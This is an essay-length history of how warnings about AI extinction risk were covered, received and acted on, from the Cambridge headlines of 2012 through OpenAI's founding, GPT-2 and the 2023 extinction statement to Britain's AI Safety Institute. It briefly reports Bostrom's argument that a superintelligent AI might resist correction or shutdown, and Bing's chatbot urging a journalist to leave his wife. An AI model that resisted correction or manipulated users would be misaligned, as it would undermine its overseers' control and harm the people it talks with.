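Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, made the best case at the time that the headlines did damage. In *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, published by the Oxford Uehiro Centre, he argued that people quickly judge from surface features whether a claim is worth thinking about, and that anything associated with a silly idea seems silly too. Journalists choose the Terminator because everyone recognises it, then copy one another, and their readers come to see the research as "boffins pondering terminators". Sandberg thought important people were often more likely than others to dismiss ideas that seemed socially or politically silly.

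He saw no easy alternative. If researchers described their work so blandly that no newspaper would distort it, he thought, officials and funders would probably ignore it. He preferred to lead people slowly from one sensible claim to the next, which he admitted might take a lifetime. His argument is plausible and fits the behaviour of the humanitarian groups, but he offered no data on whether anyone had dismissed the Cambridge centre for this reason.

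Coverage ridiculing the centre is easy to find. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) said the centre planned, "believe it or not", to study a robot takeover. In The Hooded Utilitarian's *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*, an English professor who studies superheroes wrote to the founders that it was rare to find people willing to look sillier than he did.

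There is little evidence of anything more serious. The nervous lecture hosts and the remark about "flakey" subjects came before the headlines, so the coverage did not create the stigma, though it could have prolonged it. Oxford's institute disliked some of the articles but still planned to support the new centre. The physicist Stephen Hawking joined the centre's advisers, and foundations paid for its research. It is hard to find any official or legislator who later cited the 2012 headlines as a reason to ignore warnings about AI.

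Price (2023), writing with Matthew Connelly, answered a *Nature* editorial and a *Washington Post* article that had dismissed extinction risk. In the passages they quote, *Nature* objects that talk of doomsday distracts from present harms, and the *Post* calls it a "purely hypothetical risk" and quotes critics who compare belief in it to a religion. Neither passage mentions the Cambridge headlines.

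The founders' caution may have protected them. Price had said that smarter machines might arrive "this century or next", so his warning set no early date by which it could prove a false alarm. The centre also asked only for research, so nobody stood to lose much, whereas Sagan's warning about nuclear winter had seemed to require near-disarmament.

Some harm could have gone unnoticed, because a scientist who quietly decides to avoid a subject leaves no record of that decision. Carpenter learned how humanitarian groups had declined to take up the killer robots issue by talking to the people involved. Nobody seems to have similarly studied the AI researchers and officials who read the Terminator stories in 2012.

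## 2014 and 2015: Hawking, Musk and the first open letters on AI

The second wave of AI coverage lasted more than a year, compared with about a week for the Cambridge headlines of 2012. Its best-known voices were Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, neither of whom was an AI researcher. The coverage brought money and new researchers to the study of AI safety. It also led to the most serious criticism of the early warnings, that they helped create the companies now racing to build AI.

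### Warnings from famous people

On 1 May 2014 *The Independent* published an article by Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They used *Transcendence*, a new film about a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer, to introduce a warning that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. They complained that few people were studying the problem outside some small institutes, including the Cambridge centre. The headline named only Hawking, although Russell had co-written the standard university textbook on AI.

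In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue a badly specified goal and resist being corrected or switched off, because either would prevent it from reaching the goal. In his best-known example, a machine told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Bostrom warned in his preface that many of the book's points were probably wrong. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

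At a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event in October, Musk said AI was probably the biggest existential threat and that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulation. He then said that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". People remembered that line far better than his comment about regulation, and Fortune put it in a headline in July 2023, when Musk was starting his own AI company.

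In December, Hawking gave the BBC an interview about his new communication software, which used a simple form of AI to predict his next word. He said that early forms of AI had been very useful, but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

Hawking didn't say when the danger he warned of might arrive. In November 2014, Musk wrote in an online comment, which he soon deleted, that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. He didn't say what would count as seriously dangerous, so nobody can properly judge the prediction, but no disaster of the kind he feared had happened by 2024.

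### The January letter and its headlines

Tegmark, the Skype programmer Jaan Tallinn and several others had founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 to reduce risks from powerful technologies. In January 2015 the institute brought about 70 researchers to a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a three-day meeting on AI safety. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the institute invited no reporters and would not release a full list of attendees because it wanted people to speak freely.

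The open letter that followed was mild. It said AI could bring huge benefits and called for research on how to obtain them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". A companion document listed research topics. Most were fairly ordinary, such as checking that software does what its designers intended, but it also included a section on superintelligence. Hawking and Musk signed the letter, along with researchers from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought.

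CNET, a technology news site, reported that experts had signed a letter to protect mankind from machines. The BBC reported in its headline that experts had pledged to rein in AI research, although in the letter they had called for more of it.

Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, told Popular Science that its purpose was partly to calm the fears journalists were spreading. He said that a takeover by AI was "not that big of a worry for us", and that he was more concerned about systems that reach their goals in unexpected ways, such as a mortgage company's software that might break privacy law by digging too deeply into an applicant's data. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written almost entirely about superintelligence.

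Popular Science accused the journalists of lying, but then had to add an update admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. Musk had just promised the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and had talked in a video about outcomes from which civilisation could not recover. The headlines had misreported the letter, but they described a concern that some of the organisers held strongly. The letter's mild wording probably helped to attract signatures from people like Selman who did not share that concern.

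The institute released a second letter in July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. It was much blunter than the first. It called for a ban on offensive weapons that choose and attack targets beyond meaningful human control, and said such weapons could be feasible within years. More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by the announcement. The letter was about war, not extinction, but Hawking and Musk had signed it too, and many reports again used the phrase "killer robots".

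### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

A systematic count does not support the impression these headlines give that the press had turned against AI. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph for relevance to AI and for optimism, then marked any specific hopes or fears.

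Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the 30 years. Both kinds increased sharply after 2009, with little change in the balance between them. But the share of AI articles that mentioned a loss of human control more than tripled from the 1980s. Worries about jobs and machines without ethics also grew, as did hopes for AI in medicine.

The rise began well before Hawking and Musk spoke. Fast and Horvitz note that it followed advances in neural networks (programs that learn from examples) and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar. Biologists had debated recombinant DNA at the same Californian conference centre in 1975. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, had organised the AI meeting with Selman. The link between AI and the keyword "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s, long before the Terminator headlines.

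Fears about control were still rare. The workers marked only 231 mentions in three decades, in fewer than 3% of paragraphs, even though a mention counted if just one worker marked it. When the researchers checked this rule on a different fear, the military use of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. The increase is probably real, since a program trained on the newspaper data found a similar trend in Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015. However, *The New York Times* is a fairly sober newspaper, and yearly figures cannot isolate the effect of any one warning.

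### How AI researchers reacted

Many AI researchers disliked these warnings. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought that talk of killer robots distracted people from the jobs that AI might eliminate. Ng's comparison became the standard reply to Hawking and Musk. His argument is about timing, and it is weaker than it sounds, because anyone confident that millions of people would soon settle on Mars would have good reason to plan for them.

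Kambhampati (2015) was less dismissive in *Don't think of a Killer Robot*, a statement to a panel at the Buenos Aires conference. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, was glad that AI was finally getting attention, but startled by how quickly the press had moved from calling it a disappointment to predicting that it would take over. He blamed outsiders and excited reporting, but also his own colleagues, because coverage of the conference had been mostly about autonomous weapons. He wanted researchers to talk more about the benefits of AI, and the organisers of the next year's conference chose "Human-Aware AI" as its theme instead of one about stopping the risks.

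The sharpest mockery came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies. It gives an annual Luddite Award to people it thinks are holding back progress. In January 2016 the award went to "alarmists" who had predicted an AI apocalypse, and the foundation's president singled out Hawking and Musk. "Luddite" was a strange description of Musk, who had just helped to found an AI laboratory. The award also shows that organised opposition appeared before anyone had proposed a law that would cost the industry money.

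### What officials said about the long term

Musk testified in 2026 that he had also warned President Barack Obama about AI at a private meeting in 2015, according to VCPost's *Elon Musk Says He Warned Obama About AI Risks* (2026). If he did, the warning had little visible effect. Obama told *Wired* in October 2016 that he had advised his national security team not to worry much yet about machines taking over the world, and to worry more about hostile people breaking into computer systems.

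The White House published its first major report on AI the same month. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* discussed superintelligence openly, but accepted the view that general AI, able to match people across all mental tasks, was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy" because the sensible near-term steps, such as funding safety research and building expertise in government, were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. A companion research plan listed long-term safety among the subjects that deserved federal funding.

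Other official bodies took a similar position. In February 2017 the European Parliament acknowledged, in a resolution on robots and the law, that AI might eventually surpass human intellectual capacity. A House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines in its 2018 report but thought AI's real risks and opportunities were more mundane. California's legislature went furthest. In August 2018 it passed a nonbinding resolution endorsing 23 principles that the Future of Life Institute had drawn up at a second conference, including the principle that people must plan for catastrophic or existential risks from AI.

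Musk tried again in July 2017, when he told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and urged them to regulate it before it was too late. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was surprised that anyone would propose rules before knowing what they were dealing with. Musk replied that the first step was to set up an agency to learn about the subject. Because he described a problem without offering a bill, no policy window, in Kingdon's terms, could open.

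These bodies all considered the long-term risk and put it off, mainly because most experts they consulted thought general AI was far away. More careful press coverage would not have changed that view. Still, none of them treated the risk as ridiculous, which was some progress since 2012, when Price and Rees still thought that people regarded such subjects as flaky.

### Money and respectability

The clearest gain from this wave of alarm was Musk's $10 million for AI safety research, which resulted directly from the Future of Life Institute's letter and meeting. Musk announced it within days of the headlines. Nearly 300 teams applied for the first round of grants, and in July 2015 the institute gave about $7 million, including some from Open Philanthropy, to 37 of them, mostly at universities. Very few people had studied AI safety for a living before then, so the money made a real difference,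 though it would have been a trivial sum in most sciences.

Established researchers also began to publish on the subject. In June 2016 a group from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described practical difficulties such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it has not been told to avoid it. *Concrete Problems* argued that discussing accidents did not require extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and that using them could make the discussion less precise. Two months later Russell opened a research centre at Berkeley with money from Open Philanthropy. The publicity about AI risk may have made safety research easier to fund while giving researchers a reason to describe it in other terms.

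Musk gave far more to building AI than to this research. He donated at least $38 million to OpenAI, according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026).

### Did the warnings speed up the race?

The fullest version of the charge comes from Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. "Doomer" is a mostly dismissive label for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction. Ben Landau-Taylor sees no reason to expect superintelligence soon, so he is accusing these people of failing by their own standards. His argument has six steps:

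1. To persuade people that superintelligent AI is dangerous, campaigners first had to persuade them that it is achievable and immensely powerful. Ambitious people who accept this may want to build it.
2. DeepMind got its early money through these campaigners. Its first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, and Jaan Tallinn invested too.
3. Yudkowsky's arguments and the Puerto Rico conference inspired OpenAI. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed the January letter and were among OpenAI's founders later that year.
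4. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it, supplied the laboratories with staff and money. They invited the heads of AI companies to recruit at their conferences from 2015, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.
5. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded a rival, Anthropic, citing worries about safety. A company run by another large effective altruist donor soon invested $500 million.
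6. The result was foreseeable. In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two leaders of the movement whether raising awareness might speed up the research. Both thought it plausible, but neither gave a reason to think that the benefits would be greater.

He admits one mistake in his own prediction. He had imagined a race between governments, and the actual race was between American companies.

Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs for *Ego, fear and money*, published in *The New York Times*. They report that Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, and that Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million in 2010. About two years later, Hassabis visited Musk's rocket factory. Musk said he wanted to settle Mars in case of disaster on Earth, and Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed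 people there. Musk had not thought of this, and soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology.

Both events took place in private, before the wave of press coverage in 2014. Musk's interest in AI risk preceded that coverage and helped cause it.

The evidence on OpenAI is unusually good because Musk sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024, and the case made their emails public. In early 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and praised Bostrom's book. On 25 May he told Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not", according to *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He proposed a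 sort of Manhattan Project, and in June sent a plan in which safety would be "a first-class requirement".

The June plan also mentioned a letter about regulation. Altman suggested waiting to release it until the laboratory was under way, when he could present it as the result of his own thinking about the constraints the world needed. Musk replied "Agree on all" (Internal Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*). Two men who had publicly called AI a threat to humanity had decided to start building it before asking governments to control it. This is stronger support for Landau-Taylor's argument than anything he cites.

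In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI and had been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* quotes the remark. Yudkowsky had been publicly attacking companies like Altman's, so Altman was probably teasing him as well as describing what had happened.

Musk gave a different account when the case came to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He testified that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, a founder of Google, had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. Roytburg reports that he also told the jury that AI "could kill us all" and that he wanted to avoid a *Terminator* outcome.

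The dates make it doubtful that this story is the full explanation. Metz and colleagues place the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, after Musk had agreed to Altman's plan. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson puts it in 2013, which would fit better. Musk also had a reason to stress his fears, since he was seeking more than $150 billion, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that he was bitter about losing a struggle for control and now owned a competitor.

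According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), the jury found in May that Musk had sued too late, the judge dismissed the case, and Musk said he would appeal. The trial therefore did not settle who was right. SecurityWeek reports that the judge had warned the lawyers not to get sidetracked by the dangers of AI.

In the emails, fear of AI is hard to separate from fear of who would own it. Evidence filed before the trial showed Altman and Musk agreeing in 2015 to build AI more responsibly than Google and Facebook, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In documents listed by Internal Tech Emails (2026), Musk complained in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and Sutskever discussed in 2017 the danger that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence,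 or general AI). Someone could fear who would own AI without believing that it might kill everyone, but that fear still depends on the first step of Landau-Taylor's argument, that AI would be immensely powerful.

Musk now accepts much of the charge. He told *The Economist* in July 2026 that he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic then split from it, and that these steps accelerated AI, which "wasn't really my intention". In the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he also says that all roads seem to lead to acceleration. That makes his admission less damaging to him, because if every choice speeds up AI, nobody is much to blame for any particular one.

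### Would the technology have come anyway?

The usual reply to Landau-Taylor is that companies were going to build powerful AI whatever anyone said about extinction. Events in 2012 support this reply. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two students showed that a neural network could recognise objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. Baidu offered them $12 million to join. Metz and colleagues report that Hinton held an auction instead, which Google won at $44 million after bidding against Baidu and Microsoft. By the end of the year Google and Facebook were also trying to buy DeepMind, which Google eventually bought for $650 million.

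The highest-bidding companies wanted better products and did not need Yudkowsky or Bostrom to see the value of the research. Google's own researchers also invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017.

The reply shows that powerful AI would probably have arrived anyway, but gives little indication of when. OpenAI bet earlier and more heavily than its rivals on making language models larger. Google had its own chatbot but did not offer it to the public until ChatGPT forced it to respond. Without OpenAI, the public race might have started a year or several years later, though nobody can measure the difference. People who think safety research is lagging would consider even a short acceleration a serious harm.

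There were also some benefits. DeepMind's founders made Google promise to set up an ethics board and not to use their technology for military purposes, terms that Facebook refused. OpenAI and Anthropic have employed many safety researchers and published much of their work. Whether these benefits make up for the lost time depends on how much the companies' principles still affect their decisions. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) argues that those principles are giving way to an arms race for market share. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2014 article with Hawking, testified at the trial that the winner-take-all struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity.

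Landau-Taylor's charge seems partly right. Early warnings about AI helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably made the race start sooner. But the warnings that mattered most spread through a book, private introductions and a conference closed to reporters. Even if every newspaper had described the January letter accurately, Altman would probably still have written to Musk in May.

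The founding of these companies created a problem for later credibility. The people who said they feared AI the most were now building it and hoped to profit from it, so listeners could reasonably wonder whether their warnings were a form of advertising.

### GPT-2 and the phrase "too dangerous to release"

OpenAI first faced that suspicion on a large scale in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text a user gave it. It was trained on about 8 million web pages and could write several paragraphs of believable English. One sample was a news story about scientists finding a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI published a small version but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

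The company said it was worried about "malicious applications of the technology", such as writing misleading news, impersonating others online or producing spam. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to review it in six months. The announcement did not mention extinction or a loss of control. OpenAI was partly following *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2018 report from Oxford and Cambridge that had recommended that researchers think about misuse before publishing.

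Reporters turned this into a much simpler claim. *The Guardian*'s headline said the program might be too dangerous to release, according to its creators, and *Wired* called it a text generator too dangerous to make public. The British newspaper *Metro* wrote that "Elon Musk-founded" OpenAI had built an AI so powerful it had to be locked up for the good of humanity. Musk had left the company's board a year earlier.

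Many AI researchers were annoyed. Some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and pointed out that it had let journalists try the model while other scientists could not test it. In August, two recent Brown University graduates trained and released a copy of similar size, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

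GPT-2 was not good enough to be very useful to propagandists. Anyone who wanted to misuse it could have used the copy from August or the full model from November, but no flood of fake news followed, so the preparedness paradox doesn't explain why so little happened. The general worry was better founded than the worry about this model, since OpenAI began reporting in 2024 that propagandists were using its later products.

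GPT-2 has since become a stock example for people who think AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products. Katja Grace keeps hearing the question of whether safety researchers cried wolf over an early GPT model, which may refer to GPT-2. OpenAI's warning that the program could be misused was mostly a false alarm, though a hedged one. The episode is poor evidence about warnings of extinction, because OpenAI gave none. Most people who cite it remember the phrase "too dangerous to release", which came from the headlines.

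## 2023: the extinction statement and what governments did

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could hold a conversation and write an essay on request. Most people had known GPT-2 only from headlines, but anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT. Over the next year, heads of government began to discuss extinction from AI in speeches, and several governments set up bodies to study the most serious risks. The new products and warnings came within months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

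### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

The press was uneasy about AI before the warnings of spring 2023. In February, Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, published a conversation in which Microsoft's new Bing chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. In Techdirt's *2023*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher hostile to the extinction warnings, calls this a turning point.

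OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, on 14 March. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letters of 2015, published a new one. It asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter also asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization" (quoted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). Elon Musk signed it, although he had registered a new AI company about two weeks earlier. No major laboratory paused. Weiss-Blatt notes in Techdirt that many signatories did not think AI threatened human existence and had other worries, as some signatories had in 2015.

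On 29 March *TIME* published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought a six-month pause was far too short. He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The next day a reporter at the White House read out his prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die", and the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, laughed.

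AI researchers could not dismiss Geoffrey Hinton as an outsider, the way they could Hawking and Musk in 2014. He had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on neural networks. At the start of May 2023 he announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so.

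On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote in a preamble that it could be difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks and that they wanted to open up discussion. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the most notable signatories, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta, the owner of Facebook, signed the statement.

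A reporter asked Jean-Pierre about the statement the same day. She avoided saying whether President Biden agreed with it, but this time she answered seriously, saying that the country had to reduce AI's risks to benefit from it. Two press-briefing answers are weak evidence, and company heads get a politer hearing than Yudkowsky whatever they say. Still, the change suggests that the statement let respectable people discuss the subject without embarrassment, as the founders of the Cambridge centre had hoped to do in 2012.

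Headline writers had often exaggerated what researchers said in 2012 and 2015, but they had less need to in 2023. *The New York Times* accurately reported that industry leaders had warned of a "risk of extinction". The statement gave no probability, date or explanation of how extinction might happen, so even careful reporters could draw few details from it. *TIME* put "The End of Humanity" on its cover of 12 June.

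Soon afterwards, in early June, Matt Clifford, an adviser to the British prime minister, said that within two years AI could be powerful enough to kill many humans. He was describing what AI might be capable of, not predicting that it would kill people or cause extinction. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, describes a cartoon in which a man in a pub has heard that AI could kill humans within two years and says that at least they can stop worrying about climate change. People who remember only the headline could reasonably call the warning a false alarm.

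### How much of the news was about extinction

On 8 June 2023 Nerlich searched a large news database for articles that contained both "existential risk" and a term for AI. She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005. About 200 were in British newspapers, the first in 2007. The numbers began to rise around 2017, well before ChatGPT. Her search would have missed articles that used only the word "extinction", but 2,000 is still a small total for 18 years of English-language news.

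Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, measured the share of AI coverage that concerned extinction. They gathered English-language articles from national news outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and had a language model list the harms in each one. Of the 42,853 articles they could download, 16,312 reported at least one harm.

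| Type of harm | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal, such as breaches of privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images of real people | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

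The share that mentioned existential risk comes to about 1,180 articles, less than 3 percent of all the AI articles in the sample. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent versus 6.8). The figures are approximate, because the model made mistakes and Allaham and colleagues could not download most of the articles they had found. They are also averages over almost three years, and the share was probably higher in May and June 2023.

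AI coverage as a whole was not especially gloomy either. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, by Reuters Institute director Nielsen, reviews the research. A 2018 study of British news found that nearly 60 percent of articles about AI concerned companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A review of 30 studies also found that coverage was mostly positive. Nearly all this work predates ChatGPT, however, and Nielsen notes that early research on British headlines about chatbots found more warnings.

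João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The newspapers often compared AI with nuclear weapons, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. The more general theme was that AI would inevitably transform society, though nobody could say how. Magalhães thinks this served the interests of large technology companies, because it left little room for people who wanted to refuse the technology. Warnings of extinction fit easily into this coverage, since they also assume that AI will become extremely powerful.

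For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read 74 opinion articles about AI from Swedish newspapers, the latest from October 2023. Only 11 were mainly about long-term or existential risks, while 31 were about short-term risks and 32 were not about risk at all. One mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of the 11. Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 articles, none of them about long-term risk. After ChatGPT appeared, articles on short-term risks increased more than articles on long-term risks. Sweden is one small country, but its example shows how a few persistent academics can contribute much of a national debate about extinction.

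### Public opinion before and after the warnings

Fear of AI had already grown before the pause letter. Monmouth University (2023) found that the share of Americans who were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44 percent in April 2015 to 55 percent in late January 2023. The share who were very worried rose from 16 to 25 percent. The 2023 survey had a fairly large margin of error of 5.7 percentage points, but an 11-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

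The warnings of spring 2023 cannot have caused this rise. ChatGPT might have, since 60 percent of respondents had heard of products like it, but Monmouth University found that people who had heard a lot about recent AI developments were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing. Fifty-five percent already favoured a federal agency to regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

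YouGov asked a similar question in early April 2023, soon after the pause letter. Of 20,810 American adults, 46 percent were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. An earlier question in the survey had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have frightened people, so YouGov asked 1,000 others without the earlier question. The result was again 46 percent.

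The second YouGov survey also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 percent each), a pandemic (53 percent) and climate change (52 percent). A quarter of respondents were concerned about an alien invasion. Only 43 percent had said they were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than for several of the specific causes, so people evidently express more concern when a pollster names a particular danger.

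In May a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, according to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future*. The Center for AI Safety cited this figure when it released its statement. The question did not mention extinction, so people worried about jobs or democracy could also agree. Later results come from YouGov (2025) and from a late 2024 YouGov survey reported by the trade publication MarketingProfs.

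| Date | Pollster | What people worried about or agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Monmouth | AI could threaten the existence of the human race | 44% |
| January 2023 | Monmouth | The same | 55% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | AI threatens humanity's future | 61% |
| November–December 2024 | YouGov | AI will cause the end of the human race | 36% |
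| March 2025 | YouGov | The same | 37% |
| June 2025 | YouGov | The same | 43% |

These numbers can be compared over time only within each pollster's own series. Monmouth and YouGov even found opposite age patterns. In Monmouth's telephone survey, worry was highest among people aged 55 and over (61 percent) and lowest among those under 35 (46 percent). In YouGov's online survey ten weeks later, 60 percent of people under 30 were worried, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. Opinions on extinction from AI are probably not very firm if they depend this much on how pollsters ask.

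In YouGov's series, concern about extinction had fallen by ten points by the end of 2024, although many more people were using AI by then. Concern therefore did not simply rise with use, which is some reason to think that the warnings, or the novelty of chatbots, contributed to it in 2023.

General unease about AI lasted longer. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said yes was 37 percent in November 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. It rose to 52 percent in the summer of 2023 and was 52 percent again in June 2026. The increase came in the months when ChatGPT spread and the warnings appeared, so the poll results cannot be used to separate their effects. People also have many reasons besides extinction to be concerned about AI in daily life.

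An experiment within the second YouGov survey is a better test of the pause letter's effect. YouGov used three versions of a question to ask people whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57 percent when the question did not mention the letter, 61 percent when it described the letter and the fears behind it, and 60 percent when it also included critics' objections. With roughly 330 people in each group, chance could easily explain these differences. Most people supported a pause whether or not the question described the letter, though some had surely heard about the letter already.

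The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of extinction risks, tested whether a single news item could make people more aware of the risk from AI. In April 2023 it recruited 350 Americans online and divided them into seven groups of 50. Each group read one article or watched one video about extinction from AI. Participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, both before and afterwards. The researchers counted people as more aware if AI was new to their second list or ranked higher in it.

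About half became more aware after an item from *The Economist*, CNBC or CNN, or after Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, compared with about 30 percent for two Fox News items. Yudkowsky's article, the most extreme of the seven, also raised the average estimated chance of extinction the most, by 11 percentage points. It therefore did not put readers off the way Feinberg and Willer's work on climate messages would suggest.

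These results are weak evidence of lasting change. The Existential Risk Observatory questioned people immediately after showing them the item and did no long-term follow-up. Participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. The Observatory also attributes the differences between outlets to trust, but the outlets published different material. In groups of 50, the gap between 52 and 48 percent is two people.

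The most useful figure may come from the answers people gave before they saw anything. Only 12.3 percent named AI as a likely cause of extinction, up from 6.9 percent in a similar survey in December 2022. The group reports this as 178 percent growth, but the increase is 78 percent. Far fewer people think of AI unprompted than express concern when a pollster mentions it.

### What governments set up

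Britain provides the clearest link between extinction warnings and a new institution. In March 2023 its government was still proposing light regulation of AI, and in April it promised £100 million for a taskforce on the largest models. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office mentioned "existential threats" in its account of the meeting. A week after the extinction statement he announced an international summit on AI safety. The taskforce's new chair was Ian Hogarth, an investor who had written in the *Financial Times* in April about the race to build "God-like AI".

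On 26 October Sunak announced that the taskforce would become an AI Safety Institute, which would test new models for dangers before and after release. In the same speech he quoted the extinction statement, then told people not to lose sleep over the risk. The quotation is strong, direct evidence that the statement influenced him. He also wanted Britain to have a leading role in AI after leaving the European Union, but a summit on almost any AI subject would have served that purpose, so the warnings best explain why he chose safety.

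The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not mention extinction. Three of the four discussions about risks covered subjects connected with catastrophe, such as misuse and loss of control. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits.

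Governments at Bletchley also commissioned an international report on the science of AI safety, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Bengio had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, which links the report to the warnings, but his scientific reputation would have made him a natural choice anyway. The report was meant to summarise evidence and disagreements without recommending policy, so it resembles the climate panel's assessments more than the warners' own writing.

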